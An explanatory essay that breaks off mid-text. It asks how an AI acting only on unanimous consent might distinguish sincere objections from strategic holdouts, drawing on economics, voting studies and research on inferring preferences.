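# Inferring whether an objection to AI action is sincere or strategic

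## What is a strategic objection, and why would an AI need to recognise one?

A strategic objection is a refusal that someone makes or overstates to get a better offer. A sincere objection comes from someone who would rather keep things as they are. Economists know the difference from cases where one refusal can stop a plan that many people want, such as when a developer needs the last house on a block, or a company close to default needs its last few bondholders to accept new terms. A holdout is someone whose agreement is needed and who withholds it to get better terms.

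An AI that acts only where everyone affected agrees would face the same difficulty. Under this unanimity rule, the AI carries out a possible action, the proposal, if nobody affected objects, and keeps the status quo if anybody does. The rule is closer to "unanimous consent" in parliamentary procedure than to a unanimous vote, because nobody has to say yes. It gives a veto to each person the proposal would hurt, but also to each person it would help, and some of those it would help may object strategically.

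### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a powerful AI should act where people agree and hold back where they don't goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes "cohere rather than interfere". He called such an idealised wish a volition. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred's volition is for box B.

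Yudkowsky's standard does not require unanimity. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree and with how strongly they feel, and a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. But disagreement should break coherence more easily than agreement creates it, and preventing something should take less consensus than bringing something specific about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an explainer on the proposal, quotes him applying the same principle to a single person: the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of what that person's extrapolated self wants, and keep options open elsewhere.

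Before he finished the essay, he demoted these weighting rules to an optional part of the AI's starting design, partly because he feared they would require "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could replace them with better ones. The worry that requiring agreement can block all change is therefore about as old as the proposal.

If Yudkowsky's AI worked, feigned objections would have little effect on it, because it would use a model of people's minds to extrapolate what they want. Without that extrapolation, an AI would have only people's stated refusals to go on, and people could influence it by objecting strategically.

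A roughly similar method exists for a simpler task. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines many people's preferences over a list of items into one ranking. Standard voting rules return an order even where people disagree, so they have to overrule somebody. This method instead sorts the items into ranked tiers and abstains from comparing items in the same tier. A dissent parameter, τ, caps the share of people whom any comparison may contradict. It runs from 0 to just under one half, and at τ = 0 only unanimous comparisons remain. In the paper's opening example, five people rank four items. All five put A and B above C and D, so the method keeps that ordering at τ = 0. Ranking all four items from first to last would require overruling two of the five people.

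The method ranks items and does not govern an AI's actions, but it could easily be applied to them. Suppose the list has two items, the proposal and the status quo. At τ = 0, a single person who ranks the status quo higher puts both items in the same tier, so an AI that acts only when the proposal is in the higher tier would do nothing.

Unanimity is scarce even where people have no obvious reason to bargain. Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five real datasets. At τ = 0 it abstained from every comparison in three of them, including one in which 5,000 people gave their preferences among ten kinds of sushi. It abstained from 94.9% of comparisons in a fourth, and from 40.5% in the fifth, which consisted of five rankings of twenty American law schools. The sushi data yield a complete order only at τ = 0.48, which means overruling nearly half the people on some comparisons. However,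 the method treats a missing answer as possible dissent, so gaps in the data make it more likely to abstain. An AI under the unanimity rule would treat silence as consent, so it would be stuck somewhat less often.

The paper also includes a test for gaming. The researchers flipped 10% of the individual preferences, repeated this a hundred times, and recorded the largest share of collective comparisons that were reversed. For the selective rankings the share was 0% on every dataset, while one standard method reversed up to 45.8% of its comparisons on the law school dataset. This is a strength, but the test doesn't count comparisons that disappear because somebody changed an answer, which would serve a person trying to stop a proposal just as well as a reversal.

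The classic case for so cautious a rule comes from the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. Under majority voting, the minority has to put up with actions it can neither prevent nor claim compensation for. Only unanimity assures each person in advance that no collective decision will impose such actions on them. Buchanan and Tullock connect this with the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If people are the judges of their own welfare, universal agreement is the test of whether a change meets the criterion.

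Agreement in this sense can include payment. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a factory's smoke harms the people who live nearby. If clean air is worth more to the neighbours than a smoke-abatement machine costs, everyone could agree to a scheme that taxes the neighbours and helps the factory's owners pay for the machine. Compensation, which here includes changes to the proposal as well as money, is part of how a unanimity rule is supposed to work, so asking for it doesn't prove bad faith.

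### Sincere, feigned and exaggerated objections

Let v be the value of the proposal to one person relative to the status quo, measured in money. If v is positive, it is the most the person would pay to have the proposal go ahead. If v is negative, its absolute value is the least the person would accept as compensation for the proposal going ahead.

An objection is sincere if v is negative and feigned if v is positive. Someone with v = −30 who refuses is sincere, and she remains so if she adds that she would agree for 30. Someone with v = +10 who refuses would be worse off if the AI took her at her word and dropped the matter. (At v = 0 the person does not care either way.)

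A person who exaggerates misstates the size of v but not its sign. Suppose a person with v = −5 claims to need 50. She does oppose the proposal, and an AI that ignored her would leave her 5 worse off, but 45 of the 50 is overstatement. Her opposition is sincere, but the amount she claims is strategic. *Holdout Problem (Land Assembly)*, an article on the economics of buying separate plots for one project, describes how owners who bargain in sequence inflate their valuations to capture a share of the project's benefits. Strategic objections are those that are either feigned or exaggerated.

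A pretext is a false reason, and a person can give one for opposition that is real. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred does intend to kill Steve, but he is motivated by hatred, and his explanation is a rationalisation that he may well believe himself. Similarly, a resident might oppose a building project because she can't stand the neighbour who suggested it, but say that she is worried about noise. An AI that recognised the noise complaint as a pretext would have learned something about her reasons, but not that v is positive.

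Most real objections are probably mixtures. Suppose a resident values a new playground at 12 and minds its noise at 2, so her v is +10. Her complaint about the noise is true, but if she blocks the playground to get a quieter one, her objection is feigned by the definition above, because she prefers the proposal as it stands to nothing. Another resident would gain 10 in money but thinks it unfair that her neighbour would gain 40. Her v depends on whether it counts her sense of fairness. It should if v is meant to track what she would choose, since a person who would rather have no project than an unfair one has a negative v, even if the project would make her richer. The sign of v therefore depends on whether she would choose the project or nothing if her answer settled the matter and no further offer could follow. No one can observe that choice while bargaining is still open.

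### Ten residents and one refusal

In an example with invented figures, ten residents share a courtyard, and the AI that manages it proposes a rebuild. The proposal is worth v = 10 to each resident, so it is worth 100 to the group. Nine residents raise no objection. The tenth refuses and asks for 50.

The nine would gain 90 in total. If they pay the 50, they still keep 40, or about 4.4 each, whereas the status quo gives them nothing. The resident who refused gets the 50 on top of her own 10.

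| What happens | The tenth resident gets | Each of the others gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The tenth asks for 50 and the others pay | 60 | 4.4 | 100 |
| The tenth asks for 50, the others won't pay, and she stands firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten ask for 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If she can withdraw the refusal at the last minute, she loses nothing by trying. If she cannot, she trades a certain 10 for a chance p of getting 60, and gains on average if p is above one in six. She could also ask for more than 50, because the nine come out ahead at any price below 90. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock remark that under a rule of full consent the most stubborn member of a group may try for the whole surplus.

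But all ten residents are in the same position, which creates the holdout problem. If two refuse and ask for 50 each, the other eight have only 80 to meet demands for 100, so no deal is possible at those prices. If all ten refuse, they are asking for 500 and nobody is left to pay. The courtyard stays as it was, and each resident loses the 10 they would have gained if nobody had objected, even though all ten wanted the proposal.

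In the example, each person makes one demand and the bargaining ends. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that bargaining would continue and expected rational people to agree eventually. They thought the loss was mainly the time and effort people spend hiding what they want and wearing one another down. They also thought this loss grows with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate. Each person's consent is worth the entire gain to the others, but in a larger group each person is less responsible for a failure and so is slower to concede. They concluded that in many cases the loss may be too great for people to reach any agreement. If an AI's proposals affected thousands of people, the loss would be far greater than in a small group.

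Their contrasting case is a zoning practice in some American municipalities, where blocking an exception to the rules takes protests from 20% of the property owners in the area. Among ten residents that would mean two, so a lone refuser has little bargaining power, and even a stubborn owner will hesitate to turn down compensation. Raising τ above zero in Kadekodi and colleagues' method has a similar effect. But such a threshold weakens a lone objector whatever her v. Suppose the tenth resident has v = −30, because the rebuilt courtyard would have steps where she now has a ramp. The 20% rule overrides her as readily as it overrides a bluffer, although she is the person unanimity was meant to protect. Unless the rule leaves nothing to gain by feigning, an AI that wants to protect her without rewarding the bluffer has to screen objections, which means sorting them into sincere and strategic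 before it decides how to treat them.

### Two errors

False dismissal means treating a sincere objection as strategic. The resident with v = −30 objects, the AI takes this for a bluff, and the steps are installed. She loses 30 and gets no compensation, while her neighbours gain 90. The group is 60 better off, so an AI that checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

Observers could easily have made a similar mistake about Edith Macefield, an elderly woman in Seattle who in 2006 turned down an offer worth about $1 million for a house that stood in the way of a shopping development. The developers then built around three sides of it. Her refusal looked like either an attempt to get more money or a stand against developers, and the press preferred the second explanation. By most accounts, she did not object to the development and did not want to move at her age.

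False acceptance is treating a strategic objection as sincere. Suppose the tenth resident has v = +10 but says no, and the AI believes her. If it drops the proposal, her nine neighbours miss out on gains totalling 90, and she misses out on the 10 she risked by objecting. If it arranges for the neighbours to pay her 50, nobody ends up below the status quo, but people who were candid have paid someone who wasn't, and they may remember that when the next proposal is made.

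A false dismissal can harm one person greatly, while a false acceptance harms everyone else, often only slightly. Those small losses can still add up: with a thousand residents instead of ten, the other 999 would lose a total of 9,990 if the proposal were dropped. Yudkowsky's advice to be conservative about "yes" and to listen carefully for "no" amounts to tolerating many false acceptances to avoid false dismissals. How far to go in that direction depends on the stakes. An AI that doesn't judge objections must either believe them all, which lets any resident hold up the other nine, or believe none, which removes the unanimity rule.

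An AI can give too much or too little in response to an exaggerated objection. The resident with v = −5 who asks for 50 is overpaid by 45 if the AI gives her the full amount, and loses 5 if it dismisses her as a bluffer.

Correctly finding that an objection is feigned does not settle what the AI may do about it. An opinion piece on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, considers an owner who holds out when others want to build a bridge. It grants that she is bargaining strategically but maintains that she keeps her right to refuse, since a right does not lapse because total wealth would rise without it. The piece distinguishes her from someone who charges a person dying of thirst a million dollars for a drink, because she takes advantage of nobody's misfortune and the people who want the bridge merely end up with a smaller net gain. A reader who rejects the libertarian premise about property can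 still accept that a positive v shows only what she prefers, and that concluding others may build requires a further argument about whether motive matters to a right of refusal.

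## Why is a refusal alone not enough to tell?

A person who opposes the proposal says no, and so does a person who likes it but hopes to be paid for agreeing. An AI that knows only that someone refused cannot tell which of the two it is dealing with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise.

### What a refusal does to the odds

With two rival hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

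odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the objection is strategic, divided by its probability if the objection is sincere. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the objection is strategic, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the AI expects 20% of objections to be strategic (all figures here are invented), and that every strategic objection is feigned rather than exaggerated. The odds that an objection is strategic are then 1 to 4. Feigners and sincere objectors all refuse, so a refusal is equally likely from either group and the probability stays at 20%. If the AI instead noticed a cue that is four times as common among feigners as among sincere objectors, the odds would rise to 1 to 1, or 50%.

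A refusal rules out candid supporters, but it doesn't help distinguish real opponents from supporters who are holding out for a better offer. Suppose a proposal affects 1,000 people. Of these, 80 oppose it and 920 favour it, but 20 of the 920 will refuse anyway to get a better offer. A person picked at random has an 8% chance of being an opponent. If she refuses, that chance rises to 80%, because she can't be one of the 900 candid supporters. But the ratio of opponents to supporters who feign opposition is still four to one, because everyone in both groups refuses.

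The ratio is exactly 1 only if both groups always refuse. Some opponents may keep quiet because they are busy or don't want to quarrel with the neighbours. If only half of the 80 opponents speak up and all 20 feigners do, the AI receives 60 refusals, a third of them feigned. The ratio is then 2, but the AI could work this out only if it knew how many opponents had kept quiet. Counting refusals doesn't help, since 100 refusals could come from 80 opponents and 20 feigners or from 20 opponents and 80 feigners.

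### When words cost nothing

An objector can add that the rebuild would make her life miserable, but someone feigning an objection can say the same thing just as easily. Economists call such statements cheap talk, which Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines as communication in which nobody can verify a claim and a lie carries no direct penalty. Models at the other extreme let people withhold information but not lie. A resident's claim about how much she minds noise is usually cheap talk, but the AI could probably check whether she uses a wheelchair.

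The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, if the two want somewhat different things, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

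An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the courtyard rebuild will be noisy, and the AI can give a resident from 0 to 100 units of soundproofing. It wants the amount to match how much the noise bothers her on the same scale, and it considers every level equally likely. Her neighbours are paying, so she wants 10 units more than the matching amount, and the AI knows this. If the AI believed the figure she gave, a resident at 40 would say 50. If it subtracted 10 from whatever she said, she would say 60. So she can't credibly give an exact figure.

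The resident can credibly give a rough answer. Let "a little" mean below 30 and "a lot" mean above 30. The AI gives 15 units for "a little" and 65 for "a lot", the midpoints of the two ranges. A resident at exactly 30 would like 40 units, which is 25 away from both amounts, so she doesn't care which she says. Anyone below 30 does better by saying "a little", and anyone above 30 does better by saying "a lot". Nobody gains by lying, but the AI learns very little.

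How much she can credibly communicate depends on the gap between what she wants and what the AI wants for her. With a gap of 1 unit instead of 10, she could credibly choose among as many as seven levels. With a gap of 25 or more, nothing she says is informative. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if both settle on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the paper's proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on cheap talk, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything when the two sides have common interests, but when their interests are directly opposed, talk leaves both no better off than if the sender's messages had been uninformative.

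A resident who is after money is close to the bad extreme. She prefers a larger payment whatever the proposal is worth to her (v), so she will say whatever brings the most money. An opponent who needs a payment of 30 to accept the proposal would therefore say the same thing as a supporter who needs nothing.

The same refusal would be believable if it could not lead to a better offer. Suppose the AI drops any proposal that somebody refuses, and everyone knows it won't come back with better terms. A resident with v = +10 then gives up a gain of 10 by refusing, while one with v = −30 avoids a loss of 30. There is still no penalty for refusing, and the AI still can't check anybody's v, but the first resident now wants the proposal to go ahead and the second wants it dropped, so they give different answers.

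### Strategic voters who look sincere

Political scientists and economists face the same problem with elections because they see votes but not the preferences behind them. A voter whose favourite candidate has no chance may instead choose the better of the two front-runners. Kawai and Watanabe tried to estimate how many Japanese voters are prepared to do this in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (*American Economic Review*, 2013).

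Kawai and Watanabe define a strategic voter as someone who considers only the situations in which her vote would decide the result. A sincere voter always picks her favourite, but a strategic voter usually does too if her favourite is a serious contender, and their ballots then look the same. Kawai and Watanabe therefore distinguish strategic voting from misaligned voting, which they define as voting for someone other than one's favourite. They estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters are strategic, but put misaligned voting at only 1.4% to 4.2%.

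Kawai and Watanabe's 2010 working paper, which has slightly different figures, reports that 3.0% to 7.3% of strategic voters cast a misaligned vote. On that estimate, more than nine in ten strategic voters voted as sincere voters would have. Earlier studies put strategic voting at 3% to 17%, but Kawai and Watanabe argue that those studies measured misaligned voting instead. An AI could make a similar mistake by treating the number of people caught bluffing as the number who would bluff if it benefited them.

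Since the ballots look the same, the method has to rely on comparisons between places. The working paper uses the September 2005 election and 175 districts, with an average of about nine municipalities each. Kawai and Watanabe first compared municipalities within a district, where voters choose among the same candidates and hear the same news about who can win. This shows how preferences vary with age, income and schooling. A vote for a candidate doesn't prove that the candidate is the voter's favorite, so they assumed only that nobody votes for their least favorite. Their results are therefore ranges rather than single figures.

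They then compared similar municipalities in different districts. For example, one liberal town might be in a liberal district and another in a conservative district, with a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate running in each. If everyone voted sincerely, the two towns should vote alike. If some voters are strategic, the liberal candidate should do worse in the town in the conservative district, because some of his supporters there will think he can't win and switch to the centrist. The size of such differences across many districts bounds the share of strategic voters.

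The result assumes that voters come in exactly two types and that those in the same district share the same beliefs about which candidates might tie. It also assumes that people with similar demographics have similar preferences wherever they live, apart from random local differences that average out to zero. Kawai and Watanabe accept that it may be impossible to separate strategic voting from those local differences without restricting them in some way. For example, if liberals who live among conservatives tend to become more moderate, the method could wrongly count their different preferences as strategic voting. The estimated share of strategic voters also changed between versions of the paper, from a range of 75.3% to 80.3% in 2010 to a published range more than four times as wide.

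Evidence from German elections casts doubt on the two types. Germans vote once for a party list and once for a local candidate. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, Spenkuch (2018) used this system to test whether voters act as if their vote might decide the result or vote to express support for their favourite. Neither theory could explain the main features of the data, and he concluded that voters don't fall neatly into types. An earlier paper of his, *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, had estimated that about 35% of German voters abandon their favourite candidate if she is out of contention.

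People also misstate their preferences for non-strategic reasons. Meffert and colleagues (2011, *European Journal of Political Research*) found that strategic considerations explained only a small number of the insincere votes they studied, and called it misleading to count all such votes as strategic. In *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020) removed the uncertainty about preferences by telling 104 online participants how much each candidate was worth to them. Participants could vote for as many candidates as they liked. In many of the scenarios, most people neither voted for every candidate with a positive value nor cast the vote with the best expected payoff. Some apparently used simple rules, such as voting only for the top one or two. So even if an AI knew a person's v and saw her answer contradict it, it couldn't conclude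 that she was bargaining.

Even a perfect version of Kawai and Watanabe's method would give the AI only the proportion of refusals that are feigned. It could replace the invented 20% in the example above with a measured figure, but it couldn't identify which of the 100 people who refused were feigning. The method also needs many similar groups facing similar choices at the same time, as in a national election, and a single courtyard doesn't provide them.

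### What people want and how they plan

An AI could not work out what a person wants without further assumptions, even from a record of everything she has ever done, which is far more data than the hundreds of comparable contests that elections offer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a NeurIPS paper.

They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function, R, is how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together, the two parts produce her policy, p(R) = π, which is what she would do in every possible situation.

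The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Any set of wants is therefore compatible with any behaviour. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either. If a person wants R and pursues it sensibly, her behaviour also fits someone who wants the opposite of R and always does what she likes least. In any reasonable programming language, the second description is only slightly longer than the first. They also argue that some absurd explanations, such as her wanting nothing and acting by rote, are simpler than any explanation people would find reasonable.

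This last claim is open to dispute. Someone could divide physics into laws and starting conditions in equally absurd ways, yet physicists get good results by favouring simple theories. A reasonable account of a person may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture, and their point about opposite wants doesn't depend on it.

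They also give a much less absurd example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. She wants opposite outcomes in the two cases and reasons sensibly in both, but she does the same thing.

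A resident who refuses a rebuild may oppose it, or she may want it but expect to be offered something for agreeing. The AI could infer what she wants if it knew how she decides what to say, or the reverse, but it can't learn either from the refusal alone.

To apply Bayes' rule, the AI needs the probability that a supporter would refuse, which depends on how many supporters would refuse as a bargaining tactic. In the example with 1,000 people, 20 of the 920 supporters would do this, so a refusal had a 20% chance of being feigned. If 320 of them would, the chance would be 80%. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point more generally, that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until the observer assigns probabilities to the possible planners.

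### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is possible because people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions don't come from observation alone. The theorem therefore doesn't make screening hopeless, but an AI that screens objections has to bring some assumptions of its own.

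The mildest assumption is that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. This rules out someone who always does what she likes least, but it doesn't separate a real opponent from someone feigning opposition, because a supporter could sensibly refuse in the hope of getting 50.

It is more useful to assume that what a person wants stays the same when her chance of getting an offer changes. Under that assumption, the AI can look at what she does when bargaining couldn't gain her anything. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, though this also requires assumptions about her. For a resident, the AI might check whether she chose to live beside a similar courtyard before anyone proposed a rebuild. Such evidence is weaker if the two situations differ in other ways, for instance if she could manage steps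 when she moved in but can't now.

The AI could also assume that people in similar positions want similar things, as Kawai and Watanabe did with age, income and schooling. If most residents who use the ramp lose from the rebuild, a refusal from one of them is more likely to be sincere. The assumption works well for averages, but it could mislead the AI about anyone whose preferences are unusual for their position.

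Other assumptions concern the drawbacks of pretending. If lying makes most people uncomfortable, they have some reason not to fake an objection, and a detailed false story may be harder to tell than a plain "no". If a delay hurts supporters more than opponents, a person who holds out for a long time is more likely to be an opponent. Both would move the likelihood ratio away from 1, but finding out by how much requires evidence beyond the refusal.

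A wrong assumption can be worse than none. Armstrong and Mindermann warn, citing earlier work, that a mistaken model of what a person wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Suppose the AI is certain that everybody who refuses is bargaining. When the resident with v = −30 refuses, the AI treats her refusal as an opening bid. When she turns down 20, it concludes that she is holding out for more. If she refuses to name any price, it concludes that she is an exceptionally tough negotiator. Nothing she says could correct the AI, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability that starts at 100%.

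## What do the objector's other choices and interests reveal?

If an AI can't tell what a resident wants from her refusal, it could look at decisions she made when nobody was offering her anything for objecting, such as where she chose to live. Economists call this approach revealed preference. The AI could also work out what she would gain if it believed her.

### Preferences from purchases

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. If a shopper buys one thing when she could have afforded another, an observer can infer without asking her that she likes the first at least as much.

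This only works if the objector's choices are consistent, which economists test with the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) gives the standard definitions. On each occasion, a shopper faces a set of prices and buys a bundle, which is a list of quantities. Bundle x is directly revealed preferred to bundle y if she bought x when y would have cost no more, and strictly so if y would have cost less. These comparisons can form a chain, so if she chose x over y and y over z, then x is revealed preferred to z. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to z, directly or through a chain, then z is never strictly and directly revealed preferred to x.

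In an example with invented prices, a resident spends 50 a month on evenings out, some in a quiet café and some in a loud bar.

| Month | Quiet evening costs | Loud evening costs | She buys | She pays | The other month's bundle would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 10 | 2 quiet, 4 loud | 50 | 40 |
| February | 10 | 5 | 4 quiet, 2 loud | 50 | 40 |

In both January and February, she passed up the other month's bundle although it was cheaper at the time. Each bundle is therefore revealed as strictly preferred to the other, which violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If she always prefers more evenings out to fewer, no fixed set of tastes explains both months.

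The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a person's choices satisfy GARP, she could have been maximising some well-behaved utility function (a numerical score for each bundle). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, reports that similar conditions that rule out cycles fully describe many other models of choice.

But the test can be easy to pass. Suppose she had instead bought 6 quiet and 2 loud evenings in January, and 2 quiet and 6 loud in February. Each bundle would have cost 70 in the other month, which was more than she had to spend, so she never turned down one for the other and passes whatever her tastes are. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes ways to measure how demanding a test is. One, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1962, compares the shopper with somebody who picks at random among the bundles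 that use up the budget. Another finds the smallest change in her budgets that would have produced a violation.

Even a demanding test shows only that an objector's purchases fit some stable set of wants. A resident who feigns an objection to get 50 could also pass the test, because she is pursuing her wants sensibly. To learn anything about her objection, the AI has to look at what she chose and whether it relates to the proposal.

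### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward, such as 1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, and the machine learns by trial and error how to earn it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

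Economists had already developed a very similar method, dynamic discrete choice, that uses people's decisions over time to estimate what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two methods together. Both model a person who moves through a series of situations and chooses an action in each. Each action brings an immediate reward and affects which situation comes next, and she values later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. In the basic approach, an algorithm tries out a reward function, computes how someone with those wants would behave, and adjusts the function until the computed behavior matches the record as closely as possible.

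People's choices look partly random to an observer because the observer can't see everything they see. Most models therefore give each option a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the option's value to the person in suitable units. If one of two options is better by 2 units, the person picks it about seven times as often. So an odd choice is weak evidence if it happens once and strong evidence if it is repeated.

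The method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its route recommendations were 16% to 24% better by the developers' measure. However, no AI would have comparable data about a single resident.

Ng and Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero for everything does, because it makes all actions equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it doesn't prove that the person has those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if she acts optimally, an observer could remove most of this ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments.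 That wouldn't help with the deeper problem they identified, which is that the observer doesn't know how she turns her wants into actions.

It also wouldn't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling all of them wouldn't change any of her choices. The AI can detect a feigned objection without the scale, since it only needs the sign of v. But to detect an exaggerated one, it needs a choice in which she gave up something measurable, such as rent.

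### A noisy home

Suppose (with invented figures) that the AI proposes to let delivery vans into the courtyard at night. Night-time noise would rise by 5 decibels, and each resident's rent would fall by 60 a month. One resident refuses and says she couldn't stand the noise. But the AI learns that when she moved in eight months ago, she chose between two flats that seem to have differed only in noise and rent, and took the one that was 5 decibels noisier to save 20 a month.

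If she knew about the noise and could have had either flat, then avoiding 5 decibels was worth no more than 20 a month to her. The proposal offers her 60 a month for another 5 decibels. If the second 5 decibels would bother her as much as the first, her v is at least +40 a month and her objection is feigned.

Suppose that 20% of objections are feigned, and that 80% of feigners but only 10% of sincere objectors would choose the noisier flat over the quieter one. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and by Bayes' rule her choice raises the probability that she is feigning from 20% to 67%. Now suppose that half the people in each group had to take the noisier flat, perhaps because the quieter one was already gone. Then 90% of feigners and 55% of sincere objectors live in noisy flats, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the probability that she is feigning to 29%.

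*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

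Freedman and colleagues then simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds. A simulated person took the best route available to her, and a robot inferred her preferences from that choice while assuming a different list of routes. In the median trial the mistake did no harm, because the robot's plan was still as good as it would have been with the right list. But the harm was occasionally very large, especially when the robot wrongly thought the best route was open to her and didn't know about some of the routes that were. In the most extreme case, the robot takes her choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of what she wants. They also proved that the errors cancel out on average if she would choose the same thing from either list and the robot is as likely to add options as to leave them out.

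By the same logic, the AI's mistake matters little if the resident would have taken the noisy flat anyway, but a great deal if she wanted the quiet one and the landlord turned her down.

Poverty can also take away options. If she couldn't have paid another 20, she effectively had one flat to choose from. If she could have paid it only by eating less, she did have a choice, but it shows how badly she needed the money and little about how well she sleeps. If she is still that poor, she may well want the 60, and her v would then be positive even though the noise harms her. If she has found a better job since, quiet is worth more to her now than her old choice suggests.

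She might also have viewed the flat at noon and not known what it was like at night. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that estimates a person's wants, beliefs and self-control together. In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café. A single walk isn't enough to tell whether she was avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her or heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

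People sometimes make choices that go against their own values. Evans and colleagues mention a daily smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, but the researchers' model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café. People reason in much the same way. When 120 participants saw similar choices, along with earlier ones that suggested a liking for the café, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation. A lower rent may likewise have tempted the resident on the day she signed the lease, and she may have regretted it since.

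Eight months in the flat may also have taught her how badly she sleeps with noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards, even where it allowed for human error, assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. That assumption is a poor one for somebody still finding out what she likes. She may also have had a baby or started a job with early shifts, so quiet matters more to her now.

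Finally, the second 5 decibels may be worse than the first. She might sleep through steady traffic but wake up whenever a van reverses.

The AI could check several of these explanations. It could find out when the quiet flat was let, ask when she viewed hers, and see whether she had complained about noise before anyone mentioned vans. If she knew about the noise, could afford both flats, and nothing relevant has changed, her choice is fairly strong evidence. (This also assumes that she didn't choose the flat to mislead an observer, which becomes a greater worry once people know they are being screened.)

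### Options nobody has had before

Past choices can sometimes help predict how people would respond to an option nobody has faced. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so there was hardly any record of how Danes behave when it is lower. The researchers estimated Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold under the high tax, then simulated lower taxes. They concluded that a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

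The simulation is plausible because drivers had often traded money against the features of cars, and choosing a cheaper car involves the same kind of trade. The AI could similarly use the noise a resident has accepted to predict whether she'd accept slightly more. But suppose it proposes to put microphones in every flat to detect falls. If she has never traded privacy at home for safety, the AI can learn very little from her rent and shopping about whether she'd agree. It could try to break the option down into familiar parts, such as having a microphone at home, and check whether she owns a smart speaker. But she chose to buy the speaker and can unplug it, while the building would install the microphone. Past choices are therefore least informative about unusual proposals, which are the ones where an AI would most need to know whether people really object.

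### What would she gain if the AI believed her?

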